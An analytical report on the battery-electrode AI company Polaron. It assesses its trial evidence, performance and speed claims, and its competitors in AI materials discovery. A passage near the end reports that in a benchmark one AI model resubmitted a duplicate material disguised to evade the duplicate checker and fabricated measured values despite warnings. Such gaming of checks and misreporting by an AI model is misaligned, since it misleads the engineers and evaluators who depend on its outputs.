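Choi and colleagues, most of whom work for the South Korean group POSCO, came closer to a physical test. They studied a precursor, the powder that manufacturers heat with a lithium compound to make active material. Their diffusion model takes conditions such as pH, ammonia concentration and reaction time, and generates an SEM-like image in less than 5 seconds. Other software measures the size, roundness and surface texture of the particles in the image.

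They used particle swarm optimisation to find the right conditions. It starts with a group of points, each representing one set of conditions, and repeatedly moves every point towards both its own best result so far and the group's best. Unlike Bayesian optimisation, it doesn't estimate uncertainty, and it usually needs more trials. This is practical when each trial takes little computing time. At one image per trial, 40 points over 50 rounds would need 2,000 images, which would take less than three hours to compute.

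The model's images accounted for 98% of the variation in measured texture as the reaction progressed, and 91% of the variation in particle size. However, Choi and colleagues trained the model on all their labelled images, so these figures mostly show how well it fits conditions in its training data. As a better test, they made the precursor at the recommended conditions, and its measured properties were all within 5% of the predictions. Cells made from it had a 3% smaller loss of capacity than cells made from a baseline material, but this difference is so small that ruling out chance would take repeated tests.

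The recommended conditions were within the range that Choi and colleagues had already explored in one type of reactor, and the researchers warn that the model is limited outside that range. The loop optimised the particles' appearance to match targets the researchers had chosen from earlier studies, without using battery performance as a criterion.

The equivalent test for Cooper's loop would be to coat, dry and press an electrode at the recommended settings, then compare its structure and performance with the predictions. This would be harder to pass than the precursor test because the prediction must get both the shape of the particles and the connections between pores right.

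## How strong is the evidence for Polaron's claims?

Most claims about Polaron's software come from the company itself, but at least one outside group has tried its recommendations in real batteries and published an account. WMG, a manufacturing research department at the University of Warwick, worked with Polaron on a short project that was under way by September 2024, according to the Faraday Institution, which ran the scheme behind the project and published a case study a year later.

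### The LMFP trial

The project concerned lithium manganese iron phosphate (LMFP), a possible replacement for the cathode materials in today's electric cars. LMFP is lithium iron phosphate (LFP) with manganese in place of some of the iron. The iron part works at about 3.4 volts and the manganese part at about 4.1, according to *Battery Electrode Engineering Enables Fast Charging LMFP Cells Without Carbon-Coated Foil* (Sellers, Proprentner and colleagues, 2026). With 60% manganese, as in the paper, the average is about 3.8 volts, so each lithium ion delivers roughly 12% more energy than in LFP. LMFP also needs no nickel or cobalt, which are expensive.

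LMFP's main weakness is poor conduction of both ions and electrons. Manufacturers therefore make the particles very small, so that lithium travels only a short way inside each one. But small particles stick together, and Gerard Bree of WMG told the Faraday Institution that LMFP forms big clumps in the slurry. Carbon and binder do not easily reach the middle of a clump, so the particles there contribute little.

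WMG made 27 electrodes on its pilot line, varying the ratio of solid to solvent in the slurry, the mixing time, and the density to which the rollers pressed the coating. Testing every combination of three values for each setting would take 27 electrodes, but the case study does not list the combinations used. WMG sent SEM images of the electrodes to Polaron, which segmented them, generated 3D volumes and recommended a set of values. WMG then tested the recommendation in coin cells, small button-shaped batteries that researchers use for early experiments.

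The Faraday Institution says the tests validated Polaron's predictions. The case study shows the optimised electrode's advantage in a "simplified graph", but does not give the size of the advantage, the number of cells or the electrode WMG used for comparison.

The strength of this evidence depends heavily on what WMG compared the recommended electrode with. If it was one ordinary recipe, a random pick from the 27 would have had a roughly even chance of beating it. If the recommended electrode beat the best of the 27, Polaron found something that testing them all would have missed.

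Bree said the project saved a lot of time and money. In the past, WMG might have tested ten densities and picked the best, while Polaron optimised three settings together. This is an advantage over changing one setting at a time, but ordinary statistical methods also vary settings together. Box-Behnken, a common design for three settings, needs about 15 trials. Since WMG made 27 electrodes, any saving probably came from the cell tests it could skip, which would be 81 coin cells at three per electrode.

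Squires told Beadle that Polaron's models learn about performance from either real test data or physics simulations. The case study mentions WMG sending Polaron only images, which suggests the models relied on simulations. If so, this was a fairly hard test, because Polaron had to choose well without seeing any cell results. WMG made and tested the electrodes, which gives the result more weight than a company's own report would have. However, WMG was a partner in the project, and the Faraday Institution had funded the research behind Polaron.

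An electrode that works well in a coin cell is still far from being a commercial product. Sellers and colleagues' coin cells had cathode discs 14.8 millimetres across and 120 microlitres of electrolyte, although the pores of one of their denser discs would hold only about 2.4 microlitres. A production cell has much less spare electrolyte, so it can dry out in ways that a coin cell does not. It also contains long strips of electrode, which must be even from end to end and may have to bend without cracking. The Faraday Institution's *Scaling UK cathode materials towards commercial battery manufacturing* describes one possible next step. Researchers at University College London used a roll-to-roll coater, which coats a continuous strip of foil, to make electrodes with material from the company Redoxion.

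The best settings may also change with the equipment. In separate work, WMG made LMFP electrodes with 45% less solvent by switching to a twin-screw extruder, according to the Faraday Institution's *Turning the screw on electrode mixing*, so the best solvent ratio for one mixer is unlikely to be the best for another.

### A fuller paper on a different question

The October 2026 paper by Sellers and colleagues is the closest thing to a full publication from this collaboration. Its authors include Rebecca Sellers and Daniela Proprentner, who made the 27 electrodes, and Steve Kench of Polaron. But the paper does not report the trial or the settings that Polaron recommended. The researchers used a single slurry recipe, varied the press density, and compared plain aluminium foil with a more expensive foil that has a thin carbon coating. They segmented their images with Dragonfly, an existing image-analysis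 program.

Pressing greatly improved cathodes on plain foil. A lightly pressed cathode with 42% porosity delivered almost no charge at a rate that would nominally empty it in 30 minutes. One pressed to about 26% porosity still delivered nearly half its slow-discharge capacity at a faster rate, nominally 12 minutes. In a separate 300-cycle ageing test, the lightly pressed cathode lost 61% of its capacity and the most heavily pressed one lost 7%.

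The segmented images helped explain why. Hard pressing pushed LMFP particles into the foil, raising the share of its surface in contact with them from 28% to 83%. As density rose from 2.15 to 2.7 grams per cubic centimetre, electrical resistance at the foil fell by a factor of about 50. With carbon-coated foil, resistance was low at every density and pressing made little difference to performance.

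This supports Polaron's basic argument that engineers can learn what to change by measuring microstructure. It also makes the missing baseline in the LMFP trial more important. Press density was one of the three settings, so if WMG used plain foil and compared the recommended electrode with a lightly pressed one, almost any denser recipe would have looked much better.

The paper also reports the effect of contact between the coating and the foil, which a design loop could miss. The loop in Cooper's published abstracts scores an electrode on properties of the inside of the coating, such as porosity, surface area and tortuosity factor. On those properties alone, harder pressing looks bad for fast discharge because it closes the pores. But the real cells improved up to a density of 2.5 because contact with the foil mattered more. The case study does not explain whether Polaron's predictions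 took this contact into account.

There are limits on how far these results apply to a factory. To reach the highest densities, Sellers and colleagues had to press strips less than 2 centimetres wide. They warn that heavy pressing could make the electrode too brittle to wind into a cylindrical cell. They attribute some of the capacity lost after very fast charging to metallic lithium on the anode. They made three cells for each condition, and some of the main charts show only the best of the three.

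### Where does the 10% figure come from?

Polaron's best-known claim is that its software can raise a battery's energy density by more than 10%. Accounts since 2024 differ on whether it has done so. The Engineer's *Polaron wins £1m Manchester Prize for transforming advanced materials with generative AI* says the technology achieved this in a recent study, while other accounts describe it as a possibility.

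| Source | Year | Claim | What the wording suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mundell | 2024 | Optimisation can yield 10% more power | Potential |
| IEN Europe | 2025 | Papers show that over 10% more energy density is possible | Prediction |
| Henry Royce Institute | 2025 | Polaron has demonstrated over 10% | Unclear |
| The Engineer | 2025 | The technology achieved over 10% in a study | Measurement |
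| The Chemical Engineer | 2025 | A 2024 paper showed that Polaron could predict the best settings, for a 10% gain | Prediction |
| Ingenia | 2025 | Research shows that the model can add over 10% | Potential |
| Mundell | 2026 | One electrode project yielded over 10% | Measurement |

The first version is a different claim, because power is how quickly a battery delivers energy, not how much it stores. The later versions also vary in strength. On 28 March 2025, IEN Europe said a gain of more than 10% "is possible", and the Henry Royce Institute said Polaron "has demonstrated" one. *Polaron*, the Manchester Prize's page about its winner, also uses the stronger wording.

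The 2025 figure was most likely a prediction. The Chemical Engineer attributes it to a 2024 paper, probably the *Matter* paper on optimising batteries with generative AI, since the prize announcement cites that paper for its speed claim. Cooper and colleagues described the same approach in 2024, which scores each candidate with the battery simulator PyBaMM. Simulated gains can be useful, but searching for the highest score tends to exaggerate them.

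It is unclear whether the 2026 version reports a new measurement or restates the 2024 prediction. An improvement from "one project" sounds like the result of work with a customer, and Startup Mag describes a use case in which electrode design "delivered" the gain. But neither article names the project or describes a test, and the figure is the same as the year before.

None of these accounts gives a baseline or specifies whether the gain is per litre or per kilogram. The LMFP cathodes show how much the baseline matters. In a slow discharge, they all delivered about 140 milliamp-hours per gram of active material, so their capacity per unit of volume rose in proportion to density. Pressing the coating from 1.95 to 2.15 grams per cubic centimetre would raise that capacity by 10% without any AI. A 10% gain over a recipe that a good factory had already spent years tuning would be far more impressive.

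It also matters whether the 10% applies to the electrode or the whole battery cell. Suppose the cathode coating takes up 40% of a cell's volume. If the coating stores 10% more energy per litre and nothing else changes, the same energy fits in a cell about 3.6% smaller, which raises the cell's energy density by about 3.8%. The Chemical Engineer refers to a battery cell, but most other accounts refer only to "batteries" or electrodes.

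The prize announcements equate the gain with 20 extra miles of range. That is correct for a car with a 200-mile range if the whole battery improves by 10% and the maker uses all of the gain for range. With the 3.8% gain, the same car would travel about 8 miles farther.

### Why the two speed claims differ

Polaron's two main speed claims differ by a factor of about 100. The company says its software cuts the design cycle from hundreds of weeks to hundreds of hours, which would be 168 times faster, since a week has 168 hours. It also says its models can explore in a day what simulations would take 50 years to cover, which would be about 18,000 times faster.

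The larger claim compares computing time. It assumes 20,000 designs, or about 4.3 seconds per design for the AI. That speed is plausible, but an engineer with a slow simulator would not run it 20,000 times. A search with carefully chosen trials might need 300 simulations. The claim implies about 22 hours per simulation, so 300 would take about nine months on one computer, or two weeks on 20. The comparison also leaves out the time it takes to make and photograph the electrodes used to train the AI.

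Polaron's smaller claim is about how long a design cycle takes. The cycle includes making electrodes, assembling cells and testing them, and faster computing does little to speed up any of these steps. If a 100-week project spends 10 weeks on calculations, doing them 18,000 times faster still leaves 90 weeks of other work. Better predictions could save more than those 10 weeks by reducing the number of rounds of testing, which is probably the saving Polaron has in mind.

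Some tests cannot fit into the shorter cycle. Sellers and colleagues charged and discharged their cells 300 times, at a nominal three hours each way, so one round of testing takes about 1,800 hours, or nearly 11 weeks. A design cycle of a few hundred hours can produce a promising recipe, but the manufacturer would then have to check how long the battery lasts.

The weeks-to-hours figure also predates most of Polaron's work with customers. Mundell reported it in 2024, when the company was still planning its pilot studies, and repeated it in a 2025 article on the Manchester Prize and again in 2026. It therefore began as an estimate of what the method could do, and the later articles do not describe a project that confirmed it. The same is true of a 2024 claim that the software could cut research and development costs by more than half.

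Startup Mag reports a third speed claim, that the software reduces weeks or months of manual image analysis to minutes. This is the easiest to believe, because labelling images by hand is slow and computers are good at it. Squires also says one customer saved 1,000 engineer hours on image analysis, the only one of Polaron's speed figures that describes a customer's use of the software.

### A third of the world's electric cars?

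When Polaron announced its $8 million round, it said its customers included electric-car makers responsible for more than a third of global production. Startup Mag and Pulse 2.0's *Polaron* both attribute this claim to the company, and neither names a carmaker. The Innovator also reports that some of the world's top car and battery companies are customers, but the free part of its article doesn't name any.

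The claim may well be true, because electric-car production is concentrated enough that a few large customers could account for a third of it. If three carmakers each made 12% of the world's electric cars, and one team at each used Polaron's software, Polaron could accurately say that its customers made 36% of them.

But this figure measures the size of the customers and is weak evidence of how much they use the software. It would be the same whether a carmaker used Polaron's tools in every factory or in one laboratory. It also does not show that any car on the road contains an electrode that Polaron helped to design. Customers benefit from the image analysis first, so many may be using the software mainly to measure materials they already make.

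Customer use is some evidence for Polaron's claims, because large manufacturers have their own battery experts and are unlikely to keep using a tool that gives obviously wrong measurements. By September 2024, Polaron had also signed contracts with British companies to start using its generative tools, according to the Faraday Institution. (The same article reports that Polaron had closed a pre-seed round with a major venture capital fund among its backers, so the $8 million was not its first venture money.) Renewed contracts would be better evidence than new ones, because a company can sign a first contract out of curiosity.

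In an interview for S&P Global Mobility's *China Speed*, Squires set a higher standard than the announcement does, arguing that better accuracy alone matters less than making AI part of a company's standard processes, so that it consistently changes decisions. Squires sees the inertia of large companies, which have to turn pilots into normal practice, as the hardest barrier. The number of decisions that customers changed because of the software would therefore be more informative than their share of car production.

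### Outside batteries

Polaron describes its software as "material agnostic", meaning it should work on any material whose structure affects its performance and is visible in an image. Squires told Mundell in 2026 that the company works with metal alloys, ceramics and concrete, and had recently started on pharmaceuticals. Beadle's interview mentions existing partnerships in alloys and construction materials, and Ingenia adds fuel cells, bone implants and composites for wind turbines. The Innovator describes several of these fields, including pharmaceuticals, metals and ceramics, as markets Polaron plans to target.

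These accounts are compatible if Polaron has a few early projects in each field and hopes to sell more widely later. But they list applications without giving results. There is no equivalent of the LMFP trial for an alloy, a ceramic, a concrete or a pill, not even one reported without numbers.

The founders' academic research offers some support. Their segmentation methods worked well on a nickel alloy and copper ore, and SliceGAN produced realistic volumes of several materials besides electrodes, though its steel volume was less sharp. It is therefore reasonable to try using the software to measure a new material from images. Recommending how to make a better material is a much larger step, because it requires a good model of how that material performs.

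Success with batteries would not show that Polaron's AI works for turbine blades, concrete or pill coatings. Averages such as porosity explain a lot about a battery's performance, but a crack in a turbine blade may start at the single worst defect, which a few micrographs will probably miss and a model trained on them will rarely generate. Concrete's structure ranges from nanometre-sized pores to stones a few centimetres across, and engineers usually wait 28 days to measure its standard strength. A pill coating has to release a drug at the right rate, so a useful model would need to predict how the coating dissolves.

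### Why customers' results stay private

Polaron has good reasons not to publish everything it knows. Its customers' images show how they make their products, and the process settings that go with those images are close to a complete recipe. Squires told Beadle that the company keeps each customer's data separate and uses it only for that customer. A manufacturer that found a better recipe would also have little reason to tell competitors how much it had gained.

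Squires also argues that materials design is "local" and that there is no single best electrode recipe. This helps explain why an impressive result from one factory might not help an engineer in another, but it also means that one success is weak evidence that the next project will succeed. Polaron would need to show results from several factories. It could do this without revealing any recipes by publishing the percentage gain from each project, including the ones that failed.

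The company can also fairly argue that manufacturers should be able to use any gains from its software sooner than they could use a new compound. Mundell points out in a 2025 article that the software improves products a manufacturer can already make on its existing line, often with images it already collects for quality control. A public trial could test this practical advantage directly.

### A trial that would test the claims

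Other groups have shown that such a trial is possible. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Battery Electrode Design Process Using Deep Neural Network*, built 247 coin cells and trained a model to predict their capacity at seven discharge rates from each electrode's coating weight per area, thickness and porosity. They then used the model to search for a range of designs that met a performance target, built cells from that range, and found an average error of 4.5%. They used microscope images to confirm that the electrodes had been made as designed, but not as input to the model.

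Their model accounted for 89% of the variation in capacity, while ridge regression, a much simpler statistical method, accounted for 86%. A trial of Polaron's software should therefore include a rival model that uses the process settings and test results but no images. If both recommend equally good electrodes, the customer could save the cost of the microscopy. An error of 4.5% is nearly half the size of a 10% gain, so the trial would also need enough repeats to distinguish a real gain from error.

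A test of Polaron's claims should also count failures. In *AI-Guided Design and Optimization of Graphite-Based Anodes via Iterative Experimental Feedback*, researchers used Citrine's software to suggest new recipes, and four of the first five failed during manufacture. The original data contained no failed electrodes, so the software could not learn what causes failure. After the researchers added failures and tighter limits, all five recipes in the next round produced working cells. Polaron's image-based models could miss failures for a similar reason, because a slurry that will not coat the foil leaves no electrode to photograph.

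A convincing trial might work like this:

1. A manufacturer chooses an electrode that it has already tuned well, which becomes the baseline. It also fixes the measure of success in advance, such as energy per litre of cell at a stated discharge rate, with minimum standards for charging speed and lifetime.
2. It gives the same set of electrodes, settings and test results to Polaron, its own process engineers and a team using a statistical model without images. Only Polaron receives the micrographs.
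3. Each team recommends the same number of new recipes. Polaron also records the structure and performance it expects from each of its recipes.
4. The manufacturer makes every recipe on its normal line, in random order. Staff who do not know which team chose a recipe then test the cells.
5. An independent group publishes all the results, including recipes that failed, the total cost, and the time from the first image to the last test.

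The repeats must be separate batches, because cells from the same sheet share its faults. Park and colleagues cut 27–33 cells from each pair of electrode sheets, so their 247 cells came from eight or nine pairs. Suppose a manufacturer knows that energy density varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 3%. With three batches of each recipe, the 95% uncertainty in the difference between two recipes is about ±5 percentage points. A test of that size can distinguish a 10% gain from no gain, but can't reliably distinguish it from a 5% gain. With ten batches of each, the uncertainty falls to about ±2.6 points.

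This would cost much more than a set of coin cells, and a manufacturer might not want to publish the outcome, so a publicly funded project would be a more likely setting. The grant-funded battery project that Polaron was hiring for in May 2026 has several partners, who could provide the production equipment and an independent group to run the tests.

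## How does Polaron differ from other AI materials companies?

Polaron works on materials that manufacturers already use, while most of the best-funded AI materials companies look for new ones. Alix Trébaol of Serena, the firm behind Polaron's lead investor, thinks Polaron chose the better problem. In a statement that Startup Mag and Mundell quote, Trébaol argues that AI is turning atomistic discovery into a commodity and that the winners will be those who can predict what industry can manufacture. Trébaol adds that "no one but Polaron knows how to do this today".

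There is fairly good evidence that proposing new compounds has become easy and that making them is now the harder step. The claim that only Polaron can predict manufacturability is wrong as worded.

### What the discovery companies do

CuspAI, based in Cambridge, England, works like a search engine, according to Coyne (2026) in *CuspAI*. A user describes the properties a material should have, such as strength or conductivity, and an AI agent looks for candidates. In July 2026 CuspAI confirmed a $450 million round, co-led by Coyne's firm, Kleiner Perkins, that valued the company at $2.6 billion. On the same day it launched a coalition of more than 45 companies and laboratories, including Nvidia, Samsung and Hyundai, as Dina (2026) reports in *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push*. The members plan to pool data, laboratories and computing power. Pooling data is closer to Squires's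 "world's materials data" than Polaron's own practice of keeping each customer's data separate.

Two smaller discovery companies also raised money in 2026. Orbital Industries raised $50 million in June (Tech Times, *Orbital Industries Raises $50M to Use AI for Discovering Exotic New Materials*, 2026). Matter Machine, a University of Liverpool spin-out that combines AI predictions of new crystals with laboratory work, raised £4 million in October (Stamper, *Spin-out secures £4M to accelerate AI-powered materials discovery*, 2026).

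Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences are building automated laboratories as well as models. Lila says its AI proposes a hypothesis, designs and runs an experiment, learns from the result and starts again. It also says its first facility has run hundreds of thousands of experiments, though these include biology as well as materials. Periodic, co-founded by a former OpenAI vice president and a former DeepMind scientist, started with a $300 million seed round, according to McKay's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”*. Lila had raised $550 million in total by October 2025, when it was valued at more than $1.3 billion, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025).

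Both may since have raised much more. gentic.news, citing Forbes, reported that Periodic was in talks to raise at least $500 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion. Sacra, which tracks private companies, reported in June 2026 that Lila was discussing a round of about $2 billion. Neither round appears to have closed, so they aren't in the table. The table also includes Discovered Materials, which searches for chip materials, and SirenOpt, which measures materials on the production line, both discussed below.

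| Company | Main work | Latest confirmed round | Relative to Polaron's $8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuspAI | New materials | $450 million, July 2026 | 56 times |
| Lila Sciences | Automated laboratories for several sciences | $350 million, October 2025 | 44 times |
| Periodic Labs | Automated laboratories for physics and chemistry | $300 million, September 2025 | 38 times |
| Orbital Industries | New materials | $50 million, June 2026 | 6 times |
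| SirenOpt | Measurement during manufacturing | $25 million, November 2026 | 3 times |
| Discovered Materials | New chip materials | $9 million, August 2026 | 1.1 times |
| Matter Machine | New crystalline materials | £4 million, October 2026 | 0.7 times |

The funding gap partly reflects the companies' different expenses. Automated laboratories need robots, instruments and people to maintain them, whereas Polaron's customers make their own electrodes and often already own the microscopes. Investors also have a reason to put more money into a discovery company, because it may come to own a valuable new material. The size of a funding round is therefore poor evidence of whose technology works best.

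### Has discovery become a commodity?

The standard way to predict whether a proposed crystal is stable is density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical calculation that takes a lot of computing. Riebesell and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of machine-learning model that could screen candidates first. They found that one kind, universal interatomic potentials, had become good enough to do this with little computing. These models estimate the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them for a wide range of compounds.

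Screening materials with a model still produces errors. A crystal is stable if no mixture of other compounds containing the same atoms has a lower energy. If a candidate's energy is 0.02 electronvolts per atom above that of the lowest-energy mixture, but the model's estimate is 0.03 too low, the candidate looks stable when it isn't. Riebesell and colleagues warn that even accurate models can let through unexpectedly many false positives when candidates lie close to the stability limit.

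Engineers also need to know more than whether a material is stable. Columbia Engineering describes research on models that run about 1,000 times faster than traditional methods but can distort the tiny atomic vibrations that help determine how well a material conducts heat and how much it expands. A model can therefore rank well on energy predictions and still be wrong about the property a customer wants.

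So Trébaol is right about lists of plausible crystals, which many groups can now produce in bulk, but not about materials that work in a product. The investor World Fund similarly argues that models are becoming commodities while private experimental data keeps its value. This would explain why investors still pay so much for discovery companies, which have laboratories, partners and data as well as a model.

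World Fund's argument is less favorable to Polaron than Trébaol's. The fund says that software alone has high profit margins but "almost no defensibility", and that a company becomes harder to displace as it adds laboratory feedback, patents on materials or its own production. Polaron is close to the software end of that range.

### More than 500 candidates, one plausible recipe

In August 2026, Discovered Materials, a startup in San Francisco, published *Material Discovery Bench*, a test that separates proposing a material from working out how to make it. In computer chips, stacking memory directly on top of the processor would save energy by shortening the distance data travels, but the stack is hard to cool because its insulating layers conduct heat poorly. The test is for AI models to find new insulators that conduct heat well.

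The company gave the task to seven general-purpose language models, working as agents. Each run lasted for 30–100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that such models process). To count, a material had to meet several conditions at once in computer calculations:

- a thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre-kelvin
- a dielectric constant below 10, which limits electrical interference between neighbouring wires
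- a minimum stiffness, both when stretched and when sheared
- dynamic stability, meaning that small vibrations do not make the crystal fall into a different structure

All seven models found materials that passed. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged four per run. Altogether the models produced more than 500 candidates.

Each model also had to write a recipe for making its material as a thin film. Thin-film specialists wrote the marking criteria, and a language model applied them. The company says the specialists reviewed and calibrated the grading. It gives a full breakdown for four of the seven models.

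| Model | Critically flawed | Possible to try, but unlikely to work | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65 | 14 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 143 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 214 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 465 | 44 | 1 |

(For the two Claude models, these counts add up to slightly more than the number of submissions that the company states, but the difference is too small to matter.)

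The most common flaw was that a recipe had no reasonable way to form the right crystal structure. The grader judged about 91% of the recipes not worth attempting, and some were dangerous. Discovered Materials was trying to make the one candidate with a plausible recipe but had reported no success by 20 October, according to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August*.

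This supports the view that making materials is now the harder part, at least for the models in the test. More than one of the 500 materials might still be makeable, since a bad recipe may reflect the model's weak knowledge of thin-film chemistry, and a specialist might find a better route. Some of the compositions may also have been known already. EconoTimes points out that a material counted as new if there was no record of anyone depositing it as a thin film under the specified conditions.

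Other researchers have also found that predicted materials can be hard to make. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* explains that density functional theory often favours low-energy structures that cannot be made in a laboratory. MIT (2026) describes AI's "enormous libraries of theoretical materials" and the slow trial and error of working out how to make them. Even a successful synthesis can be hard to confirm. In 2023 the researchers behind A-Lab, an automated laboratory, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. According to Helix, a Northwestern University magazine, other chemists objected that some were not new and that the X-ray measurements did not always identify them clearly.

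But Polaron works on manufacturing rather than laboratory synthesis. A chemist who makes a gram of a new cathode compound has shown that the compound can exist. A manufacturer then has to turn tonnes of it into an even, durable coating at an acceptable cost, and Polaron's software could help with that step. The benchmark therefore supports Trébaol's general point that making things is difficult, but it doesn't show that Polaron has solved any part of the problem.

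### Is Polaron the only company that can do this?

Several groups already try to predict which compounds a laboratory can make. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* scores each proposed crystal by how likely it is that someone could make it. The paper selects several hundred promising candidates from large databases, predicts routes to them and tests some in the laboratory. MIT's model also suggests synthesis routes.

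These tools share a weakness, a shortage of recorded failures. Schlesinger and Bartel (2026) identify gaps in machine-learning models of synthesis and propose a way to judge them without a large set of failed attempts. *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery* describes a collection of 17,000 published recipes, but collecting more has limited value because researchers rarely publish recipes that did not work.

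Trébaol was probably thinking of factories, but Polaron is not the only company using AI there either. Most of the researchers who used AI to find better conditions for a cathode precursor worked for POSCO, a manufacturer. Citrine Informatics, an American software company, has gone further in one respect, because its software has learned to avoid recipes that fail during manufacture.

### Citrine's anode study

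Citrine's software learns from recipes, process settings and test results, and does not need images. *AI-Guided Design and Optimization of Graphite-Based Anodes via Iterative Experimental Feedback* (Du, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes its use to improve graphite anodes. Two of the paper's four authors work for Citrine and two for hte, the German company that ran the experiments.

The researchers started with 12 slurries and 96 coin cells from an earlier study of binders. For each cell, they had records of the ingredients, solvent, mixing and roller pressure, along with results from 30 charging cycles, which take about nine days at the nominal rates. Many of the cells performed poorly, and supposedly identical cells gave different results. The researchers kept the bad data to test how well the software worked with it.

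The software trained a random forest to predict a cell's performance and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then ranked new recipes by "likelihood of improvement", the estimated chance that a recipe would meet all the targets at once. Unlike expected improvement, this score doesn't account for how far a recipe might exceed its targets. The best recipes had an estimated chance of only about 16%.

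The researchers tried five of the suggestions, and four failed during manufacture, possibly because of their binder content. Water-based anodes normally contain a cellulose binder, which thickens the slurry, and a rubber binder, which makes the coating flexible. Four of the five recipes had less than 0.1% of the cellulose binder and the fifth had no rubber, so an experienced formulator might have rejected all five without testing them.

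For the next round, the researchers labelled each electrode by whether its slurry was even, its coating had worked and it had survived pressing. They also added combinations of binder and solvent that they knew would fail, and limited how concentrated the slurry and binder solution could be. The best score rose to about 0.33. This time all five chosen recipes produced working cells, and all contained both binders, including at least 1.6% of the cellulose one.

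| Result | Original cells | Second-round cells |
|---|---|---|
| Reached 350 milliamp-hours per gram on first discharge | 28.4% | 84.8% |
| Met the target for capacity kept after 30 cycles | 42.1% | 97.3% |

The second row shows the share of cells that met the target rising from 42.1% to 97.3%, according to the study's detailed results. The study's summary describes this as a rise in capacity retention, which would mean that the original cells had lost more than half their capacity.

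After the researchers added the second-round data, the best score rose to 0.83. They report that the new candidates met all the targets, but give no comparable success rates for a third set of cells.

The improvement is real, but its size is weak evidence of how the software would perform in a good factory, because the original electrodes came from a study with a different purpose and nobody had tuned them for these targets. No rival team worked from the same data. Human experts chose the recipes and supplied the limits that ruled out bad ones, so the study does not show how much of the improvement came from the software. The cells used lithium metal as the other electrode, which supplies far more lithium than a commercial battery contains and can hide some kinds of ageing.

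Even so, Du and colleagues published their recipes, their failures and the size of the improvement. The published account of Polaron's LMFP trial includes none of these. Du and colleagues also labelled whether a recipe passed each step, which is a direct measure of manufacturability. Polaron has not published evidence that its software can predict a failed coating, a cracked electrode or a factory's scrap rate.

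### What do images add?

If software can predict a material's performance directly from its recipe, a manufacturer may not need a model of the material's structure. There are three ways in which images of that structure might still be worth the expense.

Polaron's approach can be faster because a technician can photograph an electrode soon after pressing it, while Citrine's software needed a cell's full test results, which took about nine days. If the image predicts those results well, an engineer can drop bad recipes early and use the test equipment for better ones. This would save more time on lifetime tests, although an image of a fresh electrode may reveal little about how it will age.

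Images can also help explain a result. Du and colleagues pressed some of their electrodes at four pressures and saw the effect on capacity once they averaged several cells. Cell tests alone cannot show whether pressure helped by improving contact with the foil, by connecting the carbon or in some other way. In the LMFP work at WMG, segmented images pointed to contact with the foil.

The third possible advantage is that knowledge might carry over between factories. If the oven changes, a model that links oven temperature to battery life may fail, but one that links pore structure to performance should be more reliable, because ions respond to the pores regardless of which oven made them. The new factory would still need new data on how its settings affect the structure, but it could reuse the part of the model that links structure to performance. This is the best argument for Polaron's approach,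 though the company has not published a test of it.

However, a micrograph covers a tiny area, requires careful sample preparation and may miss the feature that matters. Citrine's approach may well be cheaper for a company that makes one product on one line and has plenty of test results. Images should help most when cell tests are slow, electrodes are expensive or engineers do not know why a recipe fails.

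### Measuring on the line and at the microscope

SirenOpt competes with Polaron for some of the same budgets but measures materials differently. Its equipment applies a cold plasma, an electrically charged gas, to a material's surface, and machine learning turns the response into estimates of several properties at once. According to AZoM's *SirenOpt Raises $25 M Series A to Scale Real-Time Materials Characterization* (2026), which carries the company's announcement, the process does not damage the product, and one version monitors a continuous sheet as it moves. Its uses include measuring battery electrodes.

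A coating line running at 100 metres a minute makes about 1.7 metres of electrode every second, while an SEM image 100 micrometres wide covers only a tenth of a millimetre. SirenOpt could therefore catch a fault in time to correct it, which a laboratory microscope usually cannot do. However, the announcement includes no accuracy figures and no claim that SirenOpt can show the shape or connections of individual pores.

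A manufacturer could use Polaron to help choose the target structure and SirenOpt to check that the production line stays close to it. The two would compete more directly if SirenOpt's measurements predicted performance well enough to make the images unnecessary.

Microscopy software, such as the Dragonfly program WMG used for its LMFP images, is closer to what Polaron sells now. Microscope makers such as ZEISS and Thermo Fisher Scientific also sell image-analysis programs, and GeoDict, from the German company Math2Market, simulates how materials behave from their 3D structure. These suppliers already have customers in the laboratories Polaron wants to reach. A microscope maker can also include better segmentation with its next instrument, which would make a separate subscription harder to justify. Such a supplier would find it harder to match Polaron's generative tools, which connect structure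 to process settings.

### Could a general-purpose AI do the same job?

General-purpose image models already do part of this work. Docherty and colleagues' segmentation method, for example, uses DINOv2. An AI agent could also write a script to measure an image instead of doing it by eye. Using only free software, the script could segment the image, run TauFactor on a 3D volume and pass the results to PyBaMM.

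Discovered Materials' benchmark contains no micrographs, so it is only indirect evidence about image analysis. But it shows that agents can keep working on a difficult technical problem through very long runs. *MADE* (2026) tests a similar ability by having agents propose materials, receive a calculated energy for each one and adjust their strategy. A carmaker's battery team could plausibly use agents like these to build a rough version of Polaron's measurement tools.

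The benchmark also shows why the team would need to check the results. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times, describing it with larger and larger repeating blocks so that the duplicate checker would miss it. In another, it invented thermal conductivities for 15 submissions in a row, although it had been told to submit measured values and warned that the grader would recalculate them. OpenAI's models cheated less, but their output became confused during long runs.

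In the benchmark, the grader's own calculation would expose an invented number, but a battery engineer who asks for a tortuosity factor usually has no second value to compare it with. A tested workflow helps here because it runs the same calculation every time, records the software version, and has a known error on electrodes that someone has measured in another way. But a competent customer can build these checks around an agent too. The benchmark is from August 2026, and newer models may need fewer checks.

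Customers' private data gives Polaron limited protection from rivals. General-purpose models are not trained on a carmaker's electrode images or process settings, but the carmaker can give that data to any software it trusts. The data protects the carmaker from its own competitors, but it protects Polaron only to the extent that moving years of images, labels and trained models to another system would be inconvenient.

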